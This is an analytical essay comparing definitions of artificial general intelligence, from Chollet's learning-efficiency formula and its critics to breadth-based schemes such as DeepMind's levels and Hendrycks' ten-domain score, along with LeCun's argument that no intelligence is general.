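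Chollet disagrees with Solomonoff about favouring the shortest program that fits the data. Suppose the training data consist of two points on a line, −0.75 with the label "false" and 0.15 with the label "true". A very short rule, answering "true" if the number is above zero, fits both. The rule fails on the next point, −0.1, which is labelled "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Chollet concludes that being prepared for the future requires information that the simplest account of the past discards. However, he chose the third point to make the short rule fail, and a different point would have favoured it. The example shows that the shortest program can be wrong, which Solomonoff would accept, but not how to choose among the longer ones.

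Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, recommends choosing the "weakest" hypothesis, the one that works while restricting the system's behaviour as little as possible. He reports that in experiments on binary arithmetic, choosing for weakness alone improved the rate of generalization by 110% to 500% over choosing for simplicity alone. Binary arithmetic is a very small domain, so these results provide little evidence about larger ones.

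### A worked case

The numbers in this example are invented. Two systems learn a new board game, and the shortest program that plays it well enough is 1,000 bits long. Each system has one possible curriculum, and for both, skill times value is 1 and generalization difficulty is 0.4.

The first system starts with 50 bits of the solution and receives 950 bits of relevant information in training. The second starts with 500 bits and receives 9,500, so it has ten times the priors and experience of the first. Its experience can exceed the length of the solution because it learns slowly, and information it fails to absorb counts again each time it appears.

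| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Priors (*P*) | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Experience (*E*) | 0.95 | 9.5 |
| *P* + *E* | 1 | 10 |
| Score (0.4 divided by *P* + *E*) | 0.4 | 0.04 |

The two systems play equally well, but the first scores ten times higher. Giving both the same generalization difficulty overstates the second system's score, because Chollet measures difficulty relative to what each system starts with, and a large head start lowers it. If the head start reduced the second system's difficulty to 0.2, its score would fall to 0.02.

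### Other definitions built on novelty

Several researchers share Chollet's distinction between skill and the ability to acquire it, and some drew it before he did. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang calls intelligence a "meta-capability" and reserves "skill" or "expertise" for what it produces. He compares this with the study of animals, which classes behaviour that depends on an individual's experience as intelligence and inherited behaviour, however complicated, as instinct. If we met an alien, he thinks, we would want to know whether it could adapt to a new environment. Giving it the Turing test would be ridiculous, in his view, because its abilities need not resemble ours.

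Wang also makes scarcity part of his definition of intelligence, which Gignac and Szodorai quote as a system's ability to adapt "while working with insufficient knowledge and resources". He thinks most of the mind's abilities would never have developed if people had always had enough of both. On this view, AIXI would hardly need intelligence, because it has unlimited computing power. Chollet treats limits on computing power, time and energy as optional additions to his formula.

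Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, comes closest to the phrase "finding unanticipated patterns". He defines general intelligence as the ability to learn anything, in principle, and expects an AGI to learn to recognize a wide range of novel patterns through different senses. It would also have to choose its own data, because the world contains far more detail than any system can process. When people select and format the data beforehand, Voss says, part of the intelligence is theirs. He accepts that generality can come at the expense of specialized skill. If IBM had also designed Deep Blue to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose illness, it would not have become chess champion, other things being equal.

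Bennett sets a higher bar for AGI, which he defines as an "artificial scientist" that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. It must plan and carry out useful experiments, learn about cause and effect, and decide when to stop exploring and use what it knows. He counts one system as more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can and some more. This rule leaves many pairs of systems unranked. For example, neither Deep Blue nor a typical person counts as more adaptable, because only Deep Blue can beat Kasparov at chess and only the person can learn a board game from its rulebook.

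Gignac and Szodorai also require novelty, but not learning. They define intelligence as the maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal, where the goal must be new to whoever is attempting it. They distinguish this from achievement, which is what someone has attained in a particular domain through instruction or practice, and from expertise, which is mastery after a great deal of practice. A bar examination tests achievement, since candidates are supposed to have studied for it. In 2024 they thought that AI systems had shown achievement and perhaps some expertise, but that there was much less evidence of intelligence, partly because developers often train systems on the material in the tests. They use "AGI" in an unusual way, to mean the tendency of AI systems that do well on one kind of test to do well on others, so even a group of weak systems could show it.

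They object that Chollet mistakes one ability for the whole of intelligence. Learning efficiency is one of 17 broad abilities in the model they favour. People who need less time to see which of two lines is longer also tend to do better on complex mental tasks (the correlation between time and performance is about −0.5), although judging the lines involves almost no learning. Much of this disagreement is about what "learning efficiency" means. In their model, it means storing new information in long-term memory, such as the names that go with a set of faces. Chollet means something much wider, which includes reasoning through unfamiliar problems. But if the speed of simple perception is part of intelligence, his formula leaves it out.

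They also find Wang's "adaptation" too broad, since skin adapts to sunlight by tanning and birds migrate partly by instinct. Wang can answer that he limits the definition to systems that process information and already classes inherited behaviour as instinct.

### Nobody can calculate the score

Chollet's formula also depends on description length, which nobody can compute in general, and its use of ratios creates a new problem. In *On a measure of intelligence*, Gurevich (2024) points out that the usual defence of description length, that changing the programming language adds at most a constant, fails for ratios. Suppose that generalization difficulty is 1/100 in one language, and that every length is a million bits greater in another. The ratio becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, which is almost exactly 1, so the same task goes from nearly the easiest possible to nearly the hardest.

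One reply is to settle on a single language with as little built-in information as possible. Gurevich accepts this in principle, but adds that no computable function stays within a fixed distance of the true description length, so even a guaranteed approximation is impossible. He doesn't think this seriously undermines Chollet's approach, because in his view it never really depended on the mathematics. Chollet himself offers the formula only as a guide for research and test design, and says that fully measuring a system's prior knowledge would generally be impractical. He advises comparing only systems with similar priors, on the same tasks and at the same level of skill, to see which needs less experience.

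That advice is useful without the formula, but the formula then provides no evidence that the definition is correct. Gurevich put the question to Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist who has defined a related ability called "educability". Valiant replied that Chollet does have a model, and asked what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to. Gurevich doubts that efficient learning is all that people mean by intelligence, though he finds it hard to deny that it is a sign of intelligence. Chollet would probably not object, since he says other definitions may be valid for other purposes.

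Bennett has a deeper objection, which also applies to Legg and Hutter. Whether a system succeeds depends on its software, the hardware that runs it and the environment, which includes the people who decide what counts as success. If the hardware or the environment changes, software that used to succeed can start to fail. He therefore thinks it is pointless to rate the software alone.

### What a large language model has experienced

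Chollet's formula assumes that a system starts each task with only its built-in priors and then trains on that task. A large language model doesn't fit this assumption, because its developers have already trained it on an enormous amount of text, some of which may bear on the task. It is unclear whether that text counts as part of the model's priors or its experience.

This makes little difference to the formula, which adds priors and experience together. In practice, though, it is hard to find out how much of the text was relevant. When a model solves a logic puzzle after seeing three examples, its experience is tiny if its training text contained no such puzzles and large if it contained thousands, but its answer may be the same in both cases.

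Under Chollet's rules, a fair test should require no more than a human-sized amount of practice, and nobody should use it to rate systems with more built-in knowledge than it assumes. Taken literally, these rules exclude most comparisons between people and language models, which are the comparisons people now care about. It seems better to make these comparisons and treat the model's extra knowledge as a reason for caution than to make none.

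In the self-published book *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) grants that larger models cover far more tasks. But he argues that they adapt to a new task mainly through prompts, further training and retrieved documents, and that a person usually chooses all of these. He does not measure how much those choices contribute. His objection to crediting the model with the adaptation is strongest when someone has tried many prompts and kept the best. A prompt that only explains the task is like a board game's rulebook, which players can read without it counting against their skill.

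### Why efficiency should matter

The two systems in the worked case play equally well, so it is not obvious why anyone should prefer the efficient one. A hospital that wants a program to find tumours in X-rays cares how many it finds, and has no reason to mind if the program needed a million training images where a student would need a few hundred. Chollet agrees that performance is a perfectly good measure when the task, as first specified, is all anyone wants from the system.

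Efficient learning matters for tasks that nobody has specified yet, because no one can collect training data for them in advance. Even when data is plentiful, it may not be enough. One finding is that 30 million training situations did not teach a deep learning model to drive by imitating the right responses. Bennett adds that a novel situation, by definition, has few examples. He argues that if two models train on the same data, the one that learns more from each example will do at least as well on unusual cases. Learning from few examples can also use fewer resources and be safer. For example, an animal that needs ten encounters with a snake to learn caution may die before it learns.

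Efficiency at known tasks is worth measuring mainly as imperfect evidence of efficiency at unknown ones. A system could learn very slowly while its developers are training it and quickly afterwards. Anyone who cares about new tasks should therefore give more weight to how fast the finished system learns than to the resources used to build it.

### The priors that people inherit

A newborn has no experience of chess or algebra, but hundreds of millions of years of evolution have shaped its brain. If we count a language model's training text against it, it seems consistent to count a child's evolutionary history against the child too.

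Chollet counts the knowledge that people inherit from evolution, but he thinks there is little of it. He relies on Core Knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology that says people are born with basic assumptions about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and space. He argues that evolution passes on information very slowly and can record only what affected survival and stayed the same for a very long time, so people can't have inherited much knowledge that other primates lack. His formula counts only the relevant information that evolution left behind, not how long evolution took. A child inherits no knowledge of chess openings, for example, whereas a language model is trained on a lot of text about them.

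Language is a harder case. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines* (2022) discusses the proposal that people are born with structure suited to learning language. If that is true, this structure is part of why a child learns to speak quickly, and it would be unreasonable to expect a machine without any such structure to learn as fast. The paper accepts Chollet's four kinds of core knowledge as a sensible starting point, but notes that it is difficult in practice to decide how much weight to give inherited structure relative to experience.

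Chollet separates inherited knowledge about the world, which he says a test should control for, from inherited strategies for learning, which he says *are* intelligence and should not be penalized. His formula doesn't separate them, since *P* includes anything in the initial system that shortens the route to the solution. He also concedes that the boundary is fluid, and that the brain's navigation machinery could go on either side of it. If training on text gives a language model better ways of learning as well as more facts, then by his reasoning the part of training that improves its learning should count toward its intelligence.

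## Intelligence as breadth of performance

Under a breadth definition, a system is generally intelligent if it performs well across a wide enough range of tasks. By this definition, it doesn't matter whether the system needed ten examples or ten billion, or whether its makers programmed in half of its knowledge.

### Why judge by results

The view has a practical advantage because anyone can observe performance, for example by giving a system a tax return to fill in. By contrast, even a language model's developers can't measure everything that Chollet's formula requires.

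Performance also determines how a program affects other people. If a program can do an accountant's work, accountants will lose clients to it, even if it learned accountancy slowly. A program that can break into a hospital's computers is equally dangerous whether or not its makers "bought" the skill with training data, as Chollet would put it.

We also judge other people's intelligence by what they can do, without scanning their brains or asking how long they studied. Alan Turing's 1950 test relies on the same kind of evidence. In a 2026 *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues start from Turing's test and conclude that some machines are now generally intelligent.

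The comparison with colleagues has a weak point because, as Chollet argues, skill at one task is evidence of general ability in a person but not in a machine like Deep Blue. Someone who defines intelligence by breadth can reasonably reply that we should test the machine's other abilities directly instead of inferring them from its chess. They would still have to decide which tasks to test and how well a system must do them.

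### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Applying this definition requires deciding what almost every part of it means.

The charter's phrase "highly autonomous" excludes some very capable systems. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes "oracles", which might answer questions better than any human but pursue no goals of their own. An oracle that only responded to questions would presumably not be AGI under the charter, however good its answers were.

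What counts as "most" work depends on whether we measure it by wages or by hours. A system without a body that outperformed people at every desk job might do most of the world's paid work by wages but less than half by hours, because so many people farm, build, cook and clean. The charter doesn't exclude physical work, but it does leave out unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children.

The standard can also change. When a machine does a job very cheaply, the price of that job falls, and people may move to work the machine can't do. A system could therefore automate most of today's valuable work and still not do most of the work that is valuable ten years later.

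OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* also describes AGI more loosely, as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", without mentioning autonomy or work. Sam Altman published new principles for the company in 2026. They are less about a future AGI and more about the present, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

### A grid of levels

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) wanted a scale for AGI instead of a single threshold. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, they reviewed nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them. One is to judge a system by its capabilities and ignore the processes behind them, so it need not think like a person or be conscious. Another is to count what a system could do, even if nobody has deployed it.

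"Levels of AGI" rates systems on a grid of performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance.

| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
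| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human |

Each level has a narrow column and a general one. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is a narrow Virtuoso. ChatGPT, as it was in 2023, is rated "Emerging AGI" because it could attempt a wide range of tasks but did most of them worse than a skilled adult. A pocket calculator is at Level 0, "No AI", whereas Musser, who uses the same two dimensions, calls it superhuman but narrow. A general example at Level 0 is Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that can handle almost any task because it pays people to do the work, including the thinking.

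Separating performance from generality helped to answer an earlier claim that AGI had arrived. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued that language models were already AGI because they could converse about almost anything. According to The Decoder, the DeepMind team replied that this breadth did not show how well the models performed.

The general column covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, and Morris and colleagues explicitly include learning new skills. This brings their definition closer to Chollet's than its emphasis on results suggests. However, Level 2 requires a system to be competent at most of these tasks, not all. Read literally, a system could meet that requirement without being competent at learning new skills, though Morris and colleagues would hardly have singled out learning if they considered it optional.

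Having only two columns limits a scheme about generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, instead proposed five levels of generality, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied they are. This seems an improvement, because a program that plays chess, Go and checkers is less narrow than Deep Blue but still not general in any ordinary sense.

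### Ten domains and a score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI at least as good as a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". It bases its list of tasks on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory from psychology, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones. Psychologists derived the theory from more than a century of statistical work on which test scores rise and fall together, and most major intelligence tests now follow it.

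The resulting scheme has ten domains worth ten points each, and an AI needs all 100 points to count as AGI. The tasks are often simple for people. One asks what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete, and another asks the system to name someone it met the day before. These are the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave two of OpenAI's models:

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
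|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues call such a profile "jagged". They also warn that developers can hide a weakness by compensating with a strength. For example, a user can paste a whole project into a model's working memory at the start of every session. The model then seems to remember the project, but this takes a lot of computation, and they expect it to fail on work that builds up over weeks.

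OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once considered defining AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reject such economic definitions, objecting that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

The scores are for models that OpenAI has since replaced, so 57% is not a measure of AI in late 2026. They also depend on judgment, because the scheme lists tasks to grade by hand rather than a fixed set of questions. Hendrycks and colleagues invite others to make their own estimates.

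### Ten faculties and no score

Google DeepMind returned to the subject in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Like Hendrycks and colleagues, the paper lists ten abilities, but the two lists overlap only partly. Eight of DeepMind's ten are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each require several of the basic ones together.

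The researchers first give the system a varied set of tasks for each faculty. An independent party has checked these tasks, and the system has not seen them. People then do the same tasks under the same conditions and with the same tools. Finally, the researchers calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. This produces a profile of ten results, which they do not combine into one number.

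So far this is a plan for a test. The paper's three profiles describe imaginary systems, and Burnell and colleagues say that good benchmarks are scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public competition to build some of these benchmarks.

Burnell and colleagues intend to measure what a system accomplishes, not how, but they don't quite succeed because they describe reasoning as normally excluding automatic pattern matching. If two systems draw the same valid conclusions from the same premises, only a claim about how they did it could credit one with reasoning and not the other. Such claims are hard to keep out of any list of mental abilities because the names of the abilities come from the study of human minds.

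### The claim that it is already here

Chen and colleagues, a group of two philosophers, a linguist and a computer scientist, think language models have already met this standard. They point out that in a Turing test in March 2025, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they recognized the actual humans. Language models have since reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, helped mathematicians prove theorems and generated scientific hypotheses that experiments confirmed.

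Chen and colleagues assume that people have general intelligence, setting aside the view that nobody does, and add that it comes in degrees. Some sceptics respond to each AI success by predicting failure at the next task, which Chen and colleagues regard as dogma rather than a scientific theory.

That criticism does not apply to Hendrycks and colleagues, who had published their requirements four months earlier and given the best model they tested 57%. It is fair when made of anyone who refuses to say what would change their mind. The two groups would probably agree about most of what the models could do, but they disagree about whether a system that cannot form lasting memories can still be generally intelligent.

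The Turing test result is weaker evidence than the rest because developers train language models to continue human writing, which is close to passing for a human in text. That training does less to explain a model's proof of a new theorem, though mathematics is only one kind of work.

A blog post titled *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the *Nature* comment switches from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if they were the same. The difference matters because many readers now associate AGI with definitions like OpenAI's, and a model could have the flexible competence that interested Turing and still be unable to do most paid jobs. The post mainly objects to the question itself rather than to the comment's answer.

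### What an average conceals

Very different systems can have the same average score. A system that gets full marks in seven of ten domains and zero in the other three averages 70%, as does one that gets 70% in all ten. The first might be brilliant at mathematics but unable to see, hear or remember yesterday, while the second is moderately capable in every domain. *From AGI to ASI* acknowledges that Legg and Hutter's measure has the same problem, because agents with similar scores may be good at almost entirely different tasks.

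A geometric mean separates the two systems. Instead of adding ten scores and dividing by ten, it multiplies them and takes the tenth root:

$$G = (s_1 \times s_2 \times \cdots \times s_{10})^{1/10}$$

The all-rounder still gets 70%, but the specialist gets zero, because any number multiplied by zero is zero. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, thinks general intelligence should work more like this. In his view, a person's abilities depend on one another, and brilliance in one cannot make up for the complete absence of another.

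The geometric mean is also flawed, because it is so sensitive near zero that a trivial improvement in a system's worst domains would count for more than anything the system could do elsewhere. If the specialist's three zeros became 1%, its arithmetic mean would rise from 70% to 70.3%, but its geometric mean would jump from zero to 25%. At 10% in each of the three, the geometric mean would reach 50%.

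Fourati tries to avoid both extremes with a family of averages that runs from the arithmetic mean through the geometric mean to one that penalizes low scores even more. Averaging the results across the whole family gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%, compared with arithmetic means of 58% and 27% (his figure for GPT-5 is a point higher than the published total). He also reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. Its score of zero for storing memories would make that mean zero, so he replaces the score with a tiny positive number. A measure of progress shouldn't depend so heavily on the size of that number.

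Human cases give another reason for doubt. Someone deaf from birth might score close to zero for auditory processing, and someone with severe amnesia might score zero for storing new memories. A geometric mean would give both an overall score near zero, although nobody would say they lack general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues seem right that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently.

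Another approach is to set a separate minimum score for each group of tasks. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes levels that a system reaches only by meeting every minimum. If the minimum is 60% in each domain, the all-rounder passes and the specialist fails. A small change in a score matters only if it moves the score above or below the minimum. The disadvantage is that someone has to choose ten minimums.

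This problem is less serious for Hendrycks and colleagues' definition than for their progress report. The definition requires an average of 100%, which a system can reach only with full marks everywhere, so no strength can compensate for a weakness in the final verdict. The problem matters more when people read a score of 57% as "more than halfway to AGI". Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90% overall and no long-term memory would be badly impaired, and they sensibly recommend reporting the whole profile, which makes the total largely unnecessary.

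### A large enough collection of narrow skills

A more basic objection to breadth definitions is that a collection of narrow programs could meet them. Suppose a company built 10,000 such programs, one for each task in the definition, and a switchboard that sent each request to the right one. The system would count as AGI, though no part of it would be more general than Deep Blue.

One reply is that people may be built the same way. Burnell and colleagues note that the human brain also has specialized parts, and they recommend judging a system as a whole, including any built-in tools and modules. A person still counts as intelligent even though one part of her brain recognizes faces and another controls her speech, so it would be inconsistent to reject a machine merely for having specialized parts.

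They admit that their recommendation has a drawback. The harness around a model (the software that controls what the model sees, remembers and can do) becomes part of what the test measures, as if using a calculator made a person more intelligent. If the system can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures its memory. They suggest at least giving the human participants the same tools.

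A stronger reply is that separate skills would not be enough, because real work combines them. There are about 166 million ways to choose three skills from a list of 1,000, and an afternoon's work may need more than three. A lawyer who questions a witness has to follow the answers, remember the documents, judge whether the witness is lying and change the plan. No company could write a separate program for every combination, so the collection would need a component that could combine skills in ways nobody had prepared. That component would be doing something much like what people mean when they define intelligence as the ability to find unanticipated patterns.

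This makes the objection unrealistic for open-ended work, but it still applies to tests. A test contains a limited number of tasks, and developers who know the tasks can prepare a model for each one. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that companies sometimes train models on questions very similar to those in the tests, and they advise evaluators to rephrase the questions or use similar but distinct ones. This catches a model that has memorized answers, but not one whose developers prepared it for that type of question, as Evans prepared ANALOGY for geometric puzzles. Burnell and colleagues go further by asking for private tasks in varied formats.

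The most direct reply is to add learning to the list, as all three detailed schemes do in some form. The collection of 10,000 programs would fail a test that required learning an unfamiliar board game from its rulebook, because none of the programs plays that game and the switchboard can't create one that does.

A system's score therefore depends on how heavily learning counts. Hendrycks and colleagues give four points out of 100 for discovering the rule behind a set of examples. They give one more for working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback, as in the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where people sort cards and are told only whether each choice was right. GPT-5 got two of these five points. Storing new memories is worth another ten. A system that could do none of this could still score 85%, though it would not be AGI.

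The learning tasks also have to be new. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test has been public for decades, and a developer could train a model on thousands of variations until card sorting was just another narrow skill. Including learning tasks therefore rules out a collection of narrow skills only if evaluators keep inventing new tasks.

### The level and the comparison group

Every breadth definition compares machines with people, but the comparison group differs. The charter mentions only "humans", Morris and colleagues use skilled adults, and Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.

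The choice of comparison group can reverse a result. Suppose a system translates Finnish into Japanese badly. It would still beat more than 99% of a representative sample of people, because hardly any of them can do this at all, but it might come last among professional Finnish-Japanese translators.

It also matters how many tests a system has to pass at once. Most people would fail to score above the human median on all ten of Burnell and colleagues' faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would manage it. The real figure must be higher, given the correlations that Spearman found, but it is certainly below half. Hendrycks and colleagues name their standard after the well-educated adult, but they say that 100% on their scale represents mastery of everything on the list, and that having a college degree is not enough. Many well-educated adults would therefore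 presumably fall short of it.

Hendrycks and colleagues also chose which domains to include. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces their ten domains to a version of the psychological theory with 16 broad abilities, six of which they left out, mostly physical or sensory ones. That version treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability, but Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two, which doubles the weight of memory. Combining the two and averaging the resulting nine domains raises GPT-5's score from 57% to 61%.

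Other choices would make a larger difference. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a measure of generality that gives half the weight to sensory and motor ability, on the grounds that having a body is central to human thinking. With the same split, GPT-5 would score about 29%, based on 57% for thinking and zero for movement. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that a well-tested theory of human abilities does not settle these choices, and that anyone who uses one to judge AI should disclose the choices they made.

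Some arbitrariness is tolerable. Driving tests also involve choices about what to include and how many mistakes to allow, and they still keep many bad drivers off the road. But an examiner can assume that a learner who parks well on one street will park well on the next, while it is often doubtful that a machine's success on one task will carry over to a similar one.

### Where the two definitions meet

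An early description of AGI combined the two definitions. Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, independently suggested it in 2001 as the title of a book that Ben Goertzel was editing. Burnell and colleagues quote the book's description of AGI, which includes breadth, in the form of solving a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts. It also includes learning to solve "new problems that they didn't know about at the time of their creation", which is close to what Chollet calls developer-aware generalization.

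The definitions have moved closer again as evaluators have tried to stop developers from preparing for tests. If the tasks are varied, private and new, and some of them require learning, a system can do well only by handling things that neither it nor its designers prepared for. And Chollet's formula already requires a wide range of tasks.

A bright ten-year-old shows how the breadth and pattern-finding definitions differ. She knows little history and no calculus, has read few books and would do badly at most paid work. She would fail every breadth standard that uses adults for comparison, and so would a machine with the same abilities. Under the pattern-finding definition, the machine would be an impressive example of general intelligence, because it could learn most of what it lacked. Someone who cares about what AI can do this year has good reason to prefer the adult standard, but the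 machine would probably learn enough to meet that standard before long.

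## The view that no intelligence is general

People are the standard for general intelligence in breadth definitions and Chollet's example of extreme generalization. LeCun thinks both uses are mistaken because people are not generally intelligent. On a podcast in December 2025, he called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" and said that people are highly specialized but imagine they are general. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

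### Are people specialists?

LeCun and three co-authors then set out the case at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They consider two reasons for calling people general. An ordinary educated adult can do many different things, such as plan, walk, recognize objects and think abstractly. People can also specialize in almost anything, from plumbing to medicine. They think both reasons are circular, because both define generality by what people can do and then use people as the model of it.

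Their main example is Magnus Carlsen. He is widely considered the greatest chess player ever, yet it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program that beats him. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. LeCun says this is because strong play requires searching a huge tree of possible moves, and people don't have the memory or speed for it. Evolution prepared people for tasks like walking and grasping, which feel easy to us but are hard for machines. This contrast is known as Moravec's paradox.

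The example shows that people can't reach the highest possible level at everything, which few would dispute, but not that there is much they can't learn. Hassabis replied that it is amazing people invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

A better argument is based on the number of possible tasks. Suppose a task is to answer yes or no to every combination of some yes/no inputs. Three inputs have eight combinations, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules for answering. With 20 inputs there are about a million combinations, and the number of possible rules has more than 300,000 digits. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a human brain can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of these rules, and that we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots.

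The arithmetic is right, but nearly all of these rules are as random as coin tosses, so someone who fails to learn one has not missed a pattern. Under the pattern-finding definition, people's generality depends on how many of the rules that *do* have a pattern they can find. They certainly miss some of those, since few people shown a stretch from the middle of pi's binary digits would work out where it came from. But we can't infer how common such failures are from the count of all possible rules.

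### No free lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the "No Free Lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain one version with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose you have tasted six kinds and all were bad. You now have to predict whether each of the other two is good or bad, so there are four possible outcomes. The table shows how many predictions three learners would get right.

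| How the two bowls really taste | Learner A predicts bad, bad | Learner B predicts good, good | Learner C predicts bad, good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, bad | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Bad, good | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Good, bad | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Good, good | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Average** | **1** | **1** | **1** |

If all possibilities are equally likely, a learner that expects the future to resemble the past does only as well as one that expects the opposite, or as any other learner. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* points out that this would make the concept of general intelligence essentially futile, and rejects the conclusion because it contradicts our experience of a highly structured world.

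The result depends on treating the four possibilities as equally likely, which amounts to assuming that six bad bowls are no evidence about the seventh. Suppose instead that "all oatmeal is bad" has a probability of 1/2, because it is the simplest rule, and the other three possibilities have 1/6 each. Learner A would then get 1.33 bowls right on average, and learner B 0.67.

Wolpert answered that anyone who prefers unequal probabilities has to justify them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he has not justified equal ones, and that assuming equal probabilities is the worst possible assumption for learning. Their reply seems right, because a theorem about a world in which nobody can learn anything does not show that general learners are impossible in ours.

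Whether our world favours simple rules is partly an empirical question. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real data are highly compressible and that neural networks have a matching preference for simplicity. In one experiment, they turned each row of data tables on subjects such as airline delays and online advertising into an image, with one pixel for each entry. They then used these images to train a type of network designed for photographs. Neighbouring pixels had no special relationship, so the network's built-in assumptions about pictures were wrong, but it still predicted well on rows it had not seen.

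They also tested GPT-3, an early large language model, on number sequences generated by simple formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15. The longer the shortest formula for a sequence, the lower the probability GPT-3 gave it, and the drop was exponential, much as in Solomonoff induction. GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text, but Goldblum and colleagues found that even untrained GPT-2 networks with random settings produced simple repeating sequences far more often than complicated ones.

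These results are good evidence that one learning method can suit many subjects. They are weaker evidence about finished systems, because Goldblum and colleagues trained a separate network for each table. Such tables are also not a random sample of the world, since people tend to collect data on things like airline delays because they expect to find a pattern.

One part of No Free Lunch holds even if situations are not equally probable. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say roughly that any method that relies on data alone will do badly in some situation where another method does well. Every such learner therefore has a bias, meaning assumptions that suit it to some situations and not others. For many standard algorithms, a person supplies this bias by choosing a set of possible rules for each problem, so part of the algorithms' apparent generality comes from that person.

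Finding unanticipated patterns must therefore involve some preparation. A preference for simple rules is one kind, but it isn't specific to any subject, so a system with only this preference could still find patterns in oatmeal, airline delays and chess that nobody had planned for. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows that some methods with this preference do very well on every structured classification problem. However, a computer can only approach these methods' answers step by step, and it can't determine whether it has reached them.

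### General without being universal

Hassabis said LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepts that any finite system has to specialize to some extent in what it is learning. But he argues that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, because it works like a Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. He thinks human brains and today's large AI models are both approximately Turing machines.

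Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that this is true of brains. Even if it is, they say, people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

The distinction between general and universal is useful, but Hassabis's argument about Turing machines does little to support it. A laptop can also run any program that fits in its memory, but people don't call it intelligent for that. Running a supplied program is much easier than discovering one from data. The claim is also doubtful for AI models. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the design behind most language models, are not Turing complete because they can take in only limited text at once, though future versions might overcome this with external memory.

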